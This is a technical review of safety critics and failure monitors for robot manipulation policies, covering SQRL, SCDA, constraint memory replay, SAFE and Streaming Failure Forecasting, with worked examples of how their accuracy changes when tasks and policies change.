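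A critic's score reflects the robot's later behaviour, so the choice of training experience matters. Early in training, the policy acts almost at random and often follows a careful movement with a reckless one. A critic trained on all of the robot's experience would therefore rate the careful movement as dangerous too. To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on a small store of recent episodes, collected while it is already rejecting actions. Among the actions that pass, they favour those with scores just below the threshold, because these reveal most about where the boundary lies.

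In the second phase, the policy trains on the harder task under this rule:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here π is the policy's own distribution over actions, π̄ is the restricted one and ε is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose the policy for a robot hand assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three finger movements, and the critic scores them 0.25, 0.04 and 0.08. With ε = 0.1, the rule removes the first movement and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, the system samples several actions and discards the risky ones. If none passes, it takes the lowest-scoring one. Training also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so the critic should have to reject fewer over time.

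The paper describes a safety layer that can adapt along with the policy, but the fine-tuning algorithm it lists never updates the critic, so the critic applies only what it learned on the first task to the second.

The critic's discount also limits how far ahead the rule can catch a drop. With the default discount of 0.7 per step, an action that makes a drop certain six steps later scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the rule rejects it. If the drop comes seven steps later, the score is about 0.08 and the action passes. The rule may still reject a later action on the way to the drop, but this helps only if a safe alternative remains.

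### A cube in a simulated hand

The manipulation test used a simulated five-fingered ShadowHand with 24 degrees of freedom. During pre-training, the hand learned to rotate a cube 90 degrees in one of four directions. The harder task increased the rotation to 135 degrees. Dropping the cube counted as a failure.

SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method compared, including four earlier approaches to safe or risk-averse learning with the same pre-training. Standard reinforcement learning without a safety critic rotated the cube better but dropped it more often. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the critic can make the policy too cautious on this task. They report the cube results as learning curves, but give rates for a simulated four-legged robot whose target speed rose from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning with the critic,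 and about three times as often without it.

The cube experiment is a mild test of transfer because the hand, the cube and the type of failure stayed the same, and only the rotation became larger. Another experiment raised the friction under the four-legged robot's feet by 25 per cent. None of the experiments introduced a new object.

### When the scores stop applying

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the robot passes through in the second phase has a discounted failure probability below ε, provided that four assumptions hold:

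- The critic's estimates are exact for the states and actions it has experienced.
- An action either cannot lead directly to a failed state or does so with a probability above ε.
- A safe action is always available.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that the robot meets later.

They make these assumptions for the proof only, not for the experiments. A new task is most likely to break the last one.

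Suppose the kitchen arm's critic learned from cups and the arm now picks up a knife. If the critic reads only positions, it gives the knife the same score as a cup in the same place. If it reads images, the knife looks unlike anything in its training data, so the score could be too high or too low. More data about knives would not be enough, because the failure indicator marked only dropped objects. Even a perfectly accurate critic would predict only whether the arm will drop the knife, not whether the blade will touch a hand. To predict that, the owners would have to define a new failure and collect examples of it.

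New dynamics cause a different error. A quick turn of the wrist may be safe with an empty pan but spill a full one. If the critic's input does not include the pan's weight, it gives both cases the same score, which reflects whichever case was more common in training.

The policy can also reach situations the critic wasn't trained on, even when the objects and physics stay the same. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns only from a policy trained solely to avoid failure. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic gets almost no data on dragging one across a table. A useful robot may need to drag the bag, so the critic's scores are least reliable for the actions it will assess most often.

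Looking further ahead can make a critic more sensitive to such changes. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid a failure during the next H steps. They trained it on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes and uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic tended to overestimate risk in the new conditions, so it intervened more often, which reduced the robot's reward and could lower its success rate.

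Ju and colleagues also train several critics and use the more pessimistic scores among them. Disagreement between the critics serves as a warning that the situation is unfamiliar. It has a second effect, however. When the score is too low, the system shifts the action in the direction a that raises predicted safety, and the size of this shift is proportional to

1 / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ_s),

where σ is the standard deviation of the critics' scores and λ_s is a fixed setting. If ‖a‖² = 1, raising σ²/λ_s from 0 to 1 halves the shift. An unfamiliar situation thus makes the risk estimate more cautious and the correction weaker. This avoids large corrections based on unreliable scores, but it leaves more of the decision to a policy that may be equally unfamiliar with the situation.

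### A fixed critic on a real arm

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) kept a safety critic fixed while a Franka robot arm improved its policy by trial and error. The critic is a world model, a network that predicts the next state and whether an action will break a constraint. They trained it on demonstrations of the task and of failures, and trained a separate recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping unsafe situations.

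Before each action, the system simulates the next few steps inside the world model and adds up the predicted violations:

C_H = Σ_{i=t..t+H} γ_risk^(i−t) · C(z_i, a_i).

Here z_i is the predicted state at step i, C is the predicted violation and γ_risk gives later violations less weight. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The current task policy chooses the later actions a_i in this sum, so the frozen world model, unlike a frozen SQRL-type critic, can produce a new estimate when the policy changes. The world model's predictions about physics and failures do not change, so this does not help with a new object.

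In four simulated pushing and football tasks, training with the system produced on average 43.6 per cent fewer episodes with failures than the same training without a critic. The researchers also replaced the world model with a simple safety critic that uses the same kind of recursion as SQRL. The table shows the number of episodes with failures during a million steps of training.

| Task | World model | Simple safety critic |
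|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 |
| Hit a ball into a goal within bounds | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit simulation of future steps. The two critics also had different networks and training objectives, so the experiment does not show how much using the current policy helped. On the vase task, the difference is smaller than the spread. Even with the better critic, hundreds or thousands of episodes included failures, which would be far too many for a task involving a knife.

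The team trained the real arm for 50 episodes on each of three tasks and reports 73.1 per cent fewer failures on average. It also reports a performance gain of 11.3 per cent, which matches the system's average improvement over its own starting scores. Calculated the same way, the gain without the critic was about 15 per cent, from lower starting scores. The critic clearly made practice safer, but the results do not show that it made learning faster.

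Much of this success probably comes from how the team collected failures. In simulation, they added noise to the pre-trained policy so that its failures would resemble those of later practice. On the real arm, an operator steered the robot into failures it was likely to meet. This made the coverage assumption roughly true for one task at a time. The team did not use a critic from one task to protect another, and they leave it to future work to build world models that cover many tasks and unseen failures.

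### Adapting a policy and its critics together

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* instead lets the critic change. Its method, SCDA, has a reward critic and a cost critic, which estimate future reward and cost. Both determine how training changes the policy, but neither blocks actions while the robot runs.

In the main experiment, a KUKA arm had to move two joints quickly towards a target and hold them there, without reaching either joint's rotation limit. The robot first learned all four targets together in simulation. To prepare it for an unknown real arm, the experimenters added 20 per cent noise to its observations and varied the joints' stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000. They then adapted the policy to one target at a time, both on the real arm and in a simulation with realistic settings. Each adaptation consisted of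 ten updates of ten episodes each, and they used five random seeds.

Each update follows one of three rules. Let g_r be the direction of change in the policy's weights that raises expected reward fastest, and g_c the direction that lowers expected cost fastest. In pre-training, the cost limit was 0.12, with a margin of 0.03 on either side.

- **Cost above 0.15:** the update follows g_c alone.
- **Cost below 0.09:** the update follows g_r alone.
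- **Cost between these values:** the update combines both directions.

If the directions in the middle band are more than 90 degrees apart, improving one goal harms the other. The method then removes the conflicting part of each before adding them:

update = x_r [ g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c ] + x_c [ g_c − (g_c·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r ].

The weights x_r and x_c are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. The first bracket becomes (1, 0) + (2/5)(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), which is at right angles to g_c. The second becomes (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1), which is at right angles to g_r. With weights of 1/2 each, the update is (0.1, 0.7).

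The dot product of an update with g_r or g_c shows how much a small step improves that goal:

| Update | Effect on reward | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of g_r and g_c, (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conflict rule, (0.1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The simple average makes the robot safer but worse at its task. The conflict rule improves safety less, but it also improves task performance. This holds only for small steps and accurate gradients. The gradients depend on the critics, so an error in the cost critic can turn g_c in the wrong direction, and the rule will then preserve progress in that direction instead of progress on safety.

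### What the policy penalty preserved

During adaptation, SCDA adds an EWC penalty that holds the policy near its pre-trained weights. The experimenters also cut the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value. They switched the cost rules and the penalty on and off to find out which mattered. The paper plots the results without listing final values, so the table describes them in words.

| Adaptation | Current target | Other targets |
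|---|---|---|
| None | Some targets lead to joint-limit violations | Same policy for all |
| Reward only | Slightly more reward, but the arm overshoots and reaches its limits | Much less safe overall |
| Reward and EWC | Also overshoots and reaches its limits | Much less safe overall |
| Reward and cost | Low cost, fastest adaptation | Clearly worse than on the current target |
| Reward, cost and EWC (SCDA) | Low cost, slower adaptation | Only slightly worse than on the current target |

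The third row gives direct evidence on whether methods against forgetting preserve safety. Coursey and colleagues could not answer this with their simulated Safe EWC arm, because it hardly learned its tasks. The KUKA policy had learned its task under a cost limit before adaptation, and the EWC penalty kept its weights close to the ones it had learned. It still became unsafe once training rewarded only speed and accuracy. EWC did not replace a cost signal at the one penalty strength tested, though a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety.

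EWC helped the policy keep its performance on the other targets. SCDA was the only strategy that improved the sum of reward and safety across all four targets, compared with no adaptation. The changes in 128 weights in the policy's last layer fit this result. Under SCDA, weights that had been more important in simulation changed less. Without the EWC penalty, the changes were larger and unrelated to importance.

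Part of the gain in safety came from caution, as the arm slowed down near targets or avoided those close to its second joint's limit. The cost formula is also a poor measure of danger, because it multiplies the distance to the target by the time left in the episode. An arm that reaches the joint limit 5 centimetres from the target incurs a tenth of the cost of one that reaches it 50 centimetres away at the same point in the episode, even though the strain on the joint may be the same.

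The researchers then tried a harder task, in which the arm had to position its gripper around a 5-centimetre box without a collision. They adapted the policy to one box position, again with 100 episodes.

| Measure | No adaptation, realistic simulation | SCDA, realistic simulation | No adaptation, real arm | SCDA, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.155 ± 0.011 | 0.163 ± 0.021 | 0.126 ± 0.055 | 0.154 ± 0.022 |
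| Average cost per step (0 is best) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Successful grasps | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The success rates are averages over five seeds and are all multiples of 20 per cent, so each seed may have contributed only one grasp. If so, success on the real arm rose from one grasp in five to three in five, which is weak evidence. The grasping test used a single box position and did not include versions without the penalty or the cost rules, so it provides no evidence about forgetting. The evidence on retention comes from four reaching targets that the robot had already practised together, so it does not cover tasks that were new to the policy.

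### Critics without a penalty

The EWC penalty applies only to the policy, so the reward and cost critics can change freely. The policy still affects them indirectly by determining which situations they learn from.

This freedom lets the cost critic adapt to the real arm. Pre-training exposes the critic to simulated arms that range from loose to very stiff, so its estimates describe a mixture of them rather than the one real arm. Training on real episodes can correct those estimates if, for example, the real arm stops sooner than most of the simulated ones and can safely move faster near a limit.

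Each adaptation phase provides only 100 episodes for one target. If the arm stays away from its joint limits throughout, the critic receives no new examples of violations and may lose what it learned about them in simulation. The critic's estimates could then be wrong when the target changes and the policy begins to explore, making that exploration less safe even if the policy has kept its old skill.

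The KUKA experiments do not test how often this happens, because they measure the policy's cost rather than the cost critic's accuracy and include no version that freezes the critics or protects their weights. The low costs under SCDA suggest that the cost critic remained good enough for four similar targets. An error in SCDA's critic does harm through the next update, whereas an error in SQRL's critic can let a dangerous action through immediately.

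### Forbidden states that become allowed again

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, observed this kind of loss in a constraint model. Their robot has to work out which states are forbidden by watching an expert. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The policy learns to collect as much reward as possible while avoiding the states that the network currently forbids.
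2. The researchers keep the policy's routes that earn more reward than the expert's, since such routes probably break a rule that the expert followed. The network then learns to tell the states on these routes from those in the demonstrations.

A suspicious route also contains many allowed states, so the network's output needs correcting. The output estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations, which equals the probability that the state is allowed multiplied by f, the share of allowed states in the data that come from demonstrations. If f is 0.4, an output of 0.3 means a 75 per cent chance that the state is allowed, and an output of 0.1 means a 25 per cent chance. The cutoff for classifying a state as allowed is therefore 0.2 instead of 0.5.

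Once the policy learns to obey a constraint, the network can forget it. Suppose the network learns that the space to the left of an obstacle is forbidden, and the policy stops going there. The next batch of data then contains no examples from the left side. Because the network uses the same weights for the whole space, updates based on other areas can make it treat the left side as allowed again. Peng and Billard call this "constraint forgetting".

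One example uses an earlier method that stores no old states. By iteration 18, the network had identified most of the obstacle. By iteration 26, the policy was moving much like the expert, and the network had begun to treat part of the forbidden area as allowed. By iteration 30, the policy had moved into that area and was breaking the true constraint.

All of this happened within a single task. The obstacle, goal and demonstrations stayed the same, and only the policy's behaviour changed. A new task would probably change the data more abruptly, but the experiment does not measure forgetting across tasks.

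Peng and Billard's remedy, constraint memory replay, saves forbidden states from each iteration and reuses them in all later ones. It keeps only the states the network rates most likely to be forbidden, between a fifth and a half of them depending on the environment. Storing whole routes would also mark many allowed states as suspicious, which could make the forbidden area too large.

They tested the method on two simulated point robots and a four-legged one, with five runs each. To measure accuracy, they divided the number of sampled points that the network correctly marked as forbidden by the number that were truly forbidden, marked as forbidden, or both. If 100 points are truly forbidden and the network marks 90, of which 60 are correct, the score is 60/130, or 0.46. The 40 forbidden points it missed and the 30 points it wrongly marked both lower the score.

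Replay made the learned constraints more accurate, most clearly around an irregular obstacle, where accuracy without replay kept oscillating after about two million training steps. Replay made little difference for the four-legged robot, which only had to stay on one side of a straight wall. None of the experiments used a robot arm, and each environment had one fixed set of forbidden states.

The stored labels come from the network itself. If the network wrongly marks a safe area as forbidden with high confidence, replay can preserve that mistake as effectively as it preserves a correct label. For the kitchen arm, examples confirmed by a person or a contact sensor would be safer to keep.

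### How many dangerous examples to replay

A critic that trains alongside an improving policy risks the same loss, because recent data contain fewer failures as the robot falls or drops things less often. Ju and colleagues therefore keep unsafe examples in a separate store and take a fixed share of every training batch from it, so that the critic doesn't forget old types of failure. *FAITH* (2026) keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe examples for the same reason. Ju and colleagues report no test of their critic without the separate store, so it is unknown how much the store helps.

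Fixed shares also change what the critic's output means. If 1 per cent of situations lead to failure but half of each batch comes from the unsafe store, a classifier that fits these batches perfectly will overstate the odds of danger by a factor of 99. A situation with a true risk of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, will receive a score of 50 per cent. At any given threshold, the critic will miss fewer dangers but raise many more false alarms, unless the team corrects the score or moves the threshold.

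Old failures can also make the critic overestimate risk, because they show what happened when an earlier, clumsier policy took over after a risky moment. A more skilful policy might recover from the same position. Srinivasan and colleagues used recent episodes to avoid this problem, but that conflicts with the advice to keep old failures for as long as possible. One solution is to store the situation and the action but recalculate the risk with the current policy, as a world model can do. A failed state, such as a blade touching a hand, remains a failure under any policy.

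### Missed dangers and false alarms

A critic can rate a dangerous action as safe or a safe one as dangerous. How a team maintains the critic affects when each error is likely. No study here compares all three approaches on one sequence of manipulation tasks, so the table combines findings from separate studies with the reasoning above.

| Critic | Likely to miss a danger when | Likely to raise a false alarm when |
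|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A new task involves objects, physics or movements outside its training data | The policy has become more skilful than the one it learned from |
| Freely trained | The policy has avoided a danger for so long that recent data contain no examples | Failures of a poor policy dominate recent data |
| Replay-trained | Nobody stored an example of that danger | Batches contain too many failures, or the failures come from a clumsier policy |

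For a kitchen arm that moves from cups to knives, replay seems the best starting point, because the critic needs to learn from new examples and still recognize the old dangers. Meanwhile, a frozen copy of the old critic could keep checking cup tasks. Letting the critic train freely on knife episodes alone would be risky, especially if the arm performs them well.

A critic that can veto actions and learns only from the arm's own practice may correct its missed dangers but keep its false alarms. If it wrongly allows an action, the arm may carry it out and cause an accident, which provides the missing example. But the arm never tries an action that the critic wrongly rejects, so the critic gets no example showing that it was safe. To correct these false alarms, the owners would have to try some of the rejected actions where a mistake does no harm, for instance in simulation or with a blunt plastic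 knife.

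## Do failure monitors stay accurate when the tasks and the policy change?

A failure monitor follows a whole episode, while a safety critic judges single actions. Several monitors for VLAs use the policy's internal features, which fine-tuning changes. On recorded runs of real arms, a frozen monitor could barely tell failing runs from successful ones after the task and policy changed. Refitting its last layer after every run recovered some accuracy, but not within the first ten runs.

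### How SAFE turns features into alarms

The monitor in *SAFE* comes in two versions. In the simpler one, a small network g turns e_i, the policy's last-layer features at planning step i, into one number. A sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the failure score is the running total:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

If four planning steps give 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the cumulative score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. Successful runs also accumulate some score, so the alarm threshold changes over the episode. With thresholds of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the alarm goes off at the fourth step. Training needs only a success or failure label for each run, so nobody has to mark when a failure happened.

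*SAFE*'s real-robot test used one unchanged VLA on a Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. *SAFE* trained the monitor on ten tasks and held back three, repeating this with five different splits. It measured how often the monitor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.868 on new runs of the ten training tasks and 0.642 on the held-back tasks. The drop was smaller in simulation, from 0.814 to 0.780 on average. *SAFE* suggests that the real failures were too varied to share one pattern in the features.

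A new task can therefore weaken a monitor even when the policy stays the same.

### Why a policy update can break an unchanged monitor

Two policies can produce the same movements from different internal features. Suppose a policy's last layer has two features, h_1 and h_2, and the motor command is then computed as 2h_1 + h_2. The monitor uses h_1 as its failure score. A failing run has features (0.9, 0.2) and a successful one has (0.3, 0.6), so the failing run correctly gets the higher score.

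Now suppose that training swaps the roles of the two features and adjusts the command to h_1 + 2h_2. The failing run has features (0.2, 0.9) and the successful one (0.6, 0.3). Their motor commands are still 2.0 and 1.2, so no test of the robot's behaviour would reveal the change. But the monitor's scores are now 0.2 for the failure and 0.6 for the success.

Real fine-tuning does not swap features this neatly, but *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* found drift in the late layers that SAFE uses as input. *SAFE* trained separate monitors for two versions of the same VLA, each for a different robot arm, because the versions' feature spaces differed. It did not test either monitor on the other version.

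### Ranking and calibration

A monitor can go wrong in its ranking or its calibration. It ranks runs well if failing runs score higher than successful ones, and it is well calibrated if the share of successful runs that trigger alarms is close to what the operator has chosen to accept, such as one in ten.

Moving the threshold can repair calibration. Suppose two failing runs have peak scores of 0.9 and 0.8, two successful runs have 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If a policy update halves every score, the failures fall to 0.45 and 0.4, and the monitor misses both. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 separates the failures from the successes again.

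Changing the threshold can't fix a monitor that ranks failures and successes in the wrong order. Suppose that after the update, the failures score 0.6 and 0.2 and the successes score 0.7 and 0.4. No threshold separates the two groups, and the table shows the result of each choice.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
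| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Every threshold that catches a failure also raises a false alarm. Moving the threshold changes how many of the highest-scoring runs trigger an alarm, but not how the runs are ranked.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score, with ties counting half. In the example, only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.6 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.25.

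Two shortcuts can inflate a failure monitor's AUROC. First, the monitor can recognise hard tasks. If task A fails in 90 of 100 runs and task B in 10 of 100, a score that only identifies the task has an AUROC of 0.90 when the tasks are pooled, although it cannot tell a successful run of task A from a failed one. Second, the monitor can track elapsed time. LIBERO ends an episode at success and lets failures run to the time limit, so elapsed time alone eventually identifies every failure. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) compares runs only within a task and ignores everything after that task's shortest run ended. Under this evaluation, elapsed time alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

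SAFE's calibration was also worse on unfamiliar tasks. SAFE set the threshold on successful runs of familiar tasks, then applied it to held-out tasks. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

### Refitting the last layer after every episode

Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF) is a monitor that keeps learning from the outcome of each episode after deployment. Jadhav and colleagues train a small network on warm-up episodes to predict failure from the policy's features. They then freeze its two hidden layers, which turn the features at each planning step into 128 numbers. These numbers, a constant, and the elapsed fraction of the time limit form a 130-number vector, z. The failure score is θ · z, where θ holds the weights of the last layer.

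After episode e, the method chooses the θ that minimises

Σ_k ρ^(e−k) · mean_c (y_k − θ · z_c)² + a ‖θ − θ_0‖² + δ ‖θ‖².

The sum covers all episodes k so far, and y_k is 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it succeeded. The mean is over the planning steps c of each episode, so a long failing episode has no more weight than a short successful one. θ_0 is the original last layer, and a sets how strongly the new layer is pulled towards it. The last term, with a small δ, keeps the weights from growing too large. The discount ρ reduces the influence of old episodes, but at the chosen value of 0.999, an episode keeps 37 per cent of its original influence after a thousand more.

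A one-weight example shows how the pull works. Suppose z is always 1, θ_0 is 0.2 and every new episode fails. If we leave out δ and the discount, the solution after N failures is (N + 0.2a) / (N + a). With a = 10, the weight is 0.47 after 5 failures and 0.87 after 50. With a = 100, it is 0.24 after 5 failures and 0.47 after 50. The pull keeps a few outcomes from overriding the original monitor, and its effect shrinks as evidence accumulates.

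This is a form of replay that needs little compute or memory. The best θ depends on past episodes only through two running sums, so the method can account for every episode without storing any. The same method would not work for updating a deep network, because the network's features would change with every update. On one processor core of a small robot computer, SFF took about 2 milliseconds per planning step and used 1 megabyte of memory.

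### Moving the threshold only after successes

The alarm threshold τ follows a separate rule. If a successful episode triggered an alarm, τ rises, and if it did not, τ falls slightly:

τ ← τ + η (alarm − α).

Here "alarm" is 1 or 0, α is the accepted false-alarm rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

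The rule comes with a guarantee. Adding up all the updates over N successes gives

τ_N − τ_start = η × (number of false alarms − αN).

The method limits peak scores to between 0 and 1. A threshold below 0 therefore always rises, and one above 1 always falls, which confines τ to a range of width 1 + η. Dividing by ηN shows that the false-alarm rate differs from α by at most

(1 + η) / (ηN) = 1.05 / (0.05N) = 21/N.

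After 100 successes, the bound is 0.21, so with a target of 0.1, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.31. After 1,000 successes, the bound is about 0.02, so the rate must be between roughly 0.08 and 0.12.

The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate over the robot's whole history, not on each new task. If 100 of 1,000 successes triggered false alarms and the next 20 all do as well, the overall rate rises only from 0.100 to 0.118, even though the monitor would be useless to the people in the kitchen on those 20 runs. Random scores also satisfy the bound, so meeting it doesn't show how many failures the monitor catches.

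A monitor must not use failed episodes to adjust its alarm threshold. If 40 of 100 episodes fail and the threshold is set to trigger alarms on 10 per cent of all episodes, the ten alarms can catch at most a quarter of the failures. When Jadhav and colleagues let failed episodes adjust the threshold on one simulated suite, the share of failures that triggered an alarm fell from 94 to 29 per cent.

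### Changing conditions in simulation

The simulated tests used SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO tasks. Each stream began with 200 normal episodes, 140 to train the network and 60 to set the first threshold. Blocks of 60 episodes followed, each with one condition: dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera, worn gripper fingers or weakened movements, or new light and objects together. The monitor received no notice of the changes. The policy stayed fixed within each stream, so these experiments test only changes in the environment.

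Jadhav and colleagues designed SFF on one suite and then tested it once on five others, with all settings fixed. The table gives ranking in episodes 21 to 60 after each change. They specified these comparisons before seeing the results.

| Test suite | Frozen monitor | SFF | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, the main test | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.030 (−0.0004 to 0.063) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.050 (0.017 to 0.081) |
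| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.021 (0.005 to 0.037) |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.033 (0.011 to 0.056) |
| LIBERO-Spatial, the team's own fine-tuned policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to 0.010) |

The gains are small. The main test result passed the planned one-sided test, but its interval just includes zero. There was no gain on the last suite, which used the same tasks as the design suite and changed only the policy, so the benefit may depend on the policy.

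Other methods beat SFF on some suites. A version without the pull, whose last layer starts from the warm-up episodes, had the highest ranking on three suites. On LIBERO-Goal, a simple measure of how unusual the features were reached 0.805 without outcome labels. A monitor that retrained on recent episodes whenever a statistical test detected a change did worse than the frozen monitor on every suite.

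The threshold rule mostly worked. False-alarm rates were 8–9 per cent overall, against a target of 10 per cent, but rose to 19–37 per cent when lighting and objects changed together.

On LIBERO-10, SFF eventually raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of failing episodes, compared with 58 per cent for the frozen monitor, at similar false-alarm rates. Some of these alarms may have come too late to matter, since elapsed time alone can identify a failure near the time limit. Before the point at which the task's shortest successful episode ended, SFF had raised an alarm in 48 per cent of failing episodes and the frozen monitor in 39 per cent.

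### Switching tasks and policies on real arms

In the real-robot data, the policy usually changes with the task. The data come from ArmnetBench, a public collection of runs on SO-101 arms, each with a person's judgement of success. Jadhav and colleagues used 434 of its runs, from four VLAs with a separately fine-tuned version for nearly every task. To recover the internal features, they fed each run's recorded camera images and joint readings back through the policy that had controlled it. They used a task only if the recalculated actions closely matched the recorded ones, which excluded two policies.

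Each stream started with 15 runs of one task, 10 to train the monitor and 5 to set its threshold. After the remaining runs of that task, the stream switched to a second policy. Of the 40 switches, 38 changed both the task and the policy's weights. The other two changed only the policy version, and the reported averages include all 40. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of new weights from that of a new task.

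| VLA | Frozen monitor | Full reset at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The full reset was given the exact time of the switch and retrained only on runs of the new task. SFF ranked failures better without this information, by 0.044 on average (95% interval 0.018 to 0.068). The old runs were apparently still useful, possibly because versions fine-tuned from the same VLA keep partly similar features. Retraining on all past runs after every 20 new ones gave a score of 0.625.

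The researchers committed in advance to comparing SFF with the frozen monitor on π0.5, π0 and MolmoAct 2. The averages, the full reset and the retraining are exploratory, because the team planned them after seeing the main results. The SmolVLA row is also exploratory, because the original run gave SFF an input that the other monitors lacked. With the strength of the pull set to a = 100 instead of 10, the planned runs gained only 0.043 on average over the frozen monitor, and nothing on π0.5.

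The frozen monitor had averaged 0.62 on its original task, so it lost most of its small advantage over chance. A SAFE-type monitor trained on the same ten runs fell from 0.68 to about 0.55. For π0, though, the frozen monitor scored about the same before the switch (0.582) as after it (0.581), so SFF improved on a monitor that was already weak.

An average of 0.656 is still low. If ten runs fail and twenty succeed, there are 200 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and the monitor rates the successful run as riskier in about 69 of them.

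SFF also takes time to improve. In the first ten runs after a switch, SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. A kitchen arm with a new knife policy would thus have an almost uninformative monitor for its first ten cuts, when nobody yet knows how the policy behaves. Supervised trials, such as those held before a new version is approved, could provide these first outcomes.

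Learning lowered performance when nothing changed. On the first task, before any switch, SFF scored 0.56, below the frozen monitor's 0.62. All of these results come from recorded data, in which an alarm never stopped the robot. The real-arm results concern ranking only, because five runs are too few to set a threshold for 10 per cent false alarms.

### Wrong and missing outcomes

SFF needs an outcome label for every episode. In a home, the owner may forget to report the outcome, or an automatic check may get it wrong. Jadhav and colleagues altered the labels in exploratory tests and measured the change in ranking.

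| Labels | Five simulated suites | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | −0.020 to −0.005 | −0.014 |
| 20% wrong | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |
| 50% missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
| All five episodes late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |

In simulation, wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. Getting 20 per cent of the labels wrong cancelled about all of SFF's gain on several suites. On the real arms, which had far fewer outcomes to learn from, losing half the labels cut the gain by about half.

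The errors in this test were random. A check that makes the same mistake every time would probably be worse, because random mistakes partly cancel out as episodes accumulate and repeated ones do not. For example, if a camera check records success whenever the cup is in the cupboard, even when the arm has knocked over a glass on the way, the monitor learns to associate knocking over glasses with success.

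The experiment applied the altered labels only to the last layer, so it doesn't measure their effect on the threshold. Suppose 60 of 100 episodes succeed and 40 fail, but someone records 10 of the failures as successes. If the monitor correctly raises an alarm on nine of those 10, the rule counts them as nine false alarms among 70 recorded successes, above its target of seven. The rule then raises the threshold, even if no true success triggered an alarm, and the monitor catches fewer failures.

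Stopping the robot at an alarm also hides whether the task would have succeeded. If every alarm stops the robot, the only successes recorded are episodes without an alarm, and each lowers the threshold by 0.005. After 100 of them, the threshold has fallen by 0.5, and the robot may be stopping in most episodes. Vetoes by a safety critic hide outcomes in the same way. The researchers simulated stopping at half of the alarms and found little effect on ranking, but they again changed only what the last layer received. A person could instead judge after each stop whether the alarm was justified.

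### A failed task is not the same as harm

The label "failure" covers very different events. In *SAFE*, it includes robots freezing, missing a grasp, running out of time or letting an object slip from the gripper, and some of these failures are harmless.

The reverse case, a successful task that does harm, is more dangerous. Suppose the kitchen arm puts a cup away correctly but brushes a person's hand with the knife in its other gripper. The task counts as a success, so if the monitor raised an alarm, SFF treats the alarm as false, raises the threshold and adjusts the last layer towards lower scores in such situations. Training a monitor on task outcomes can therefore make it less sensitive to harm, even when the outcomes are labelled correctly.

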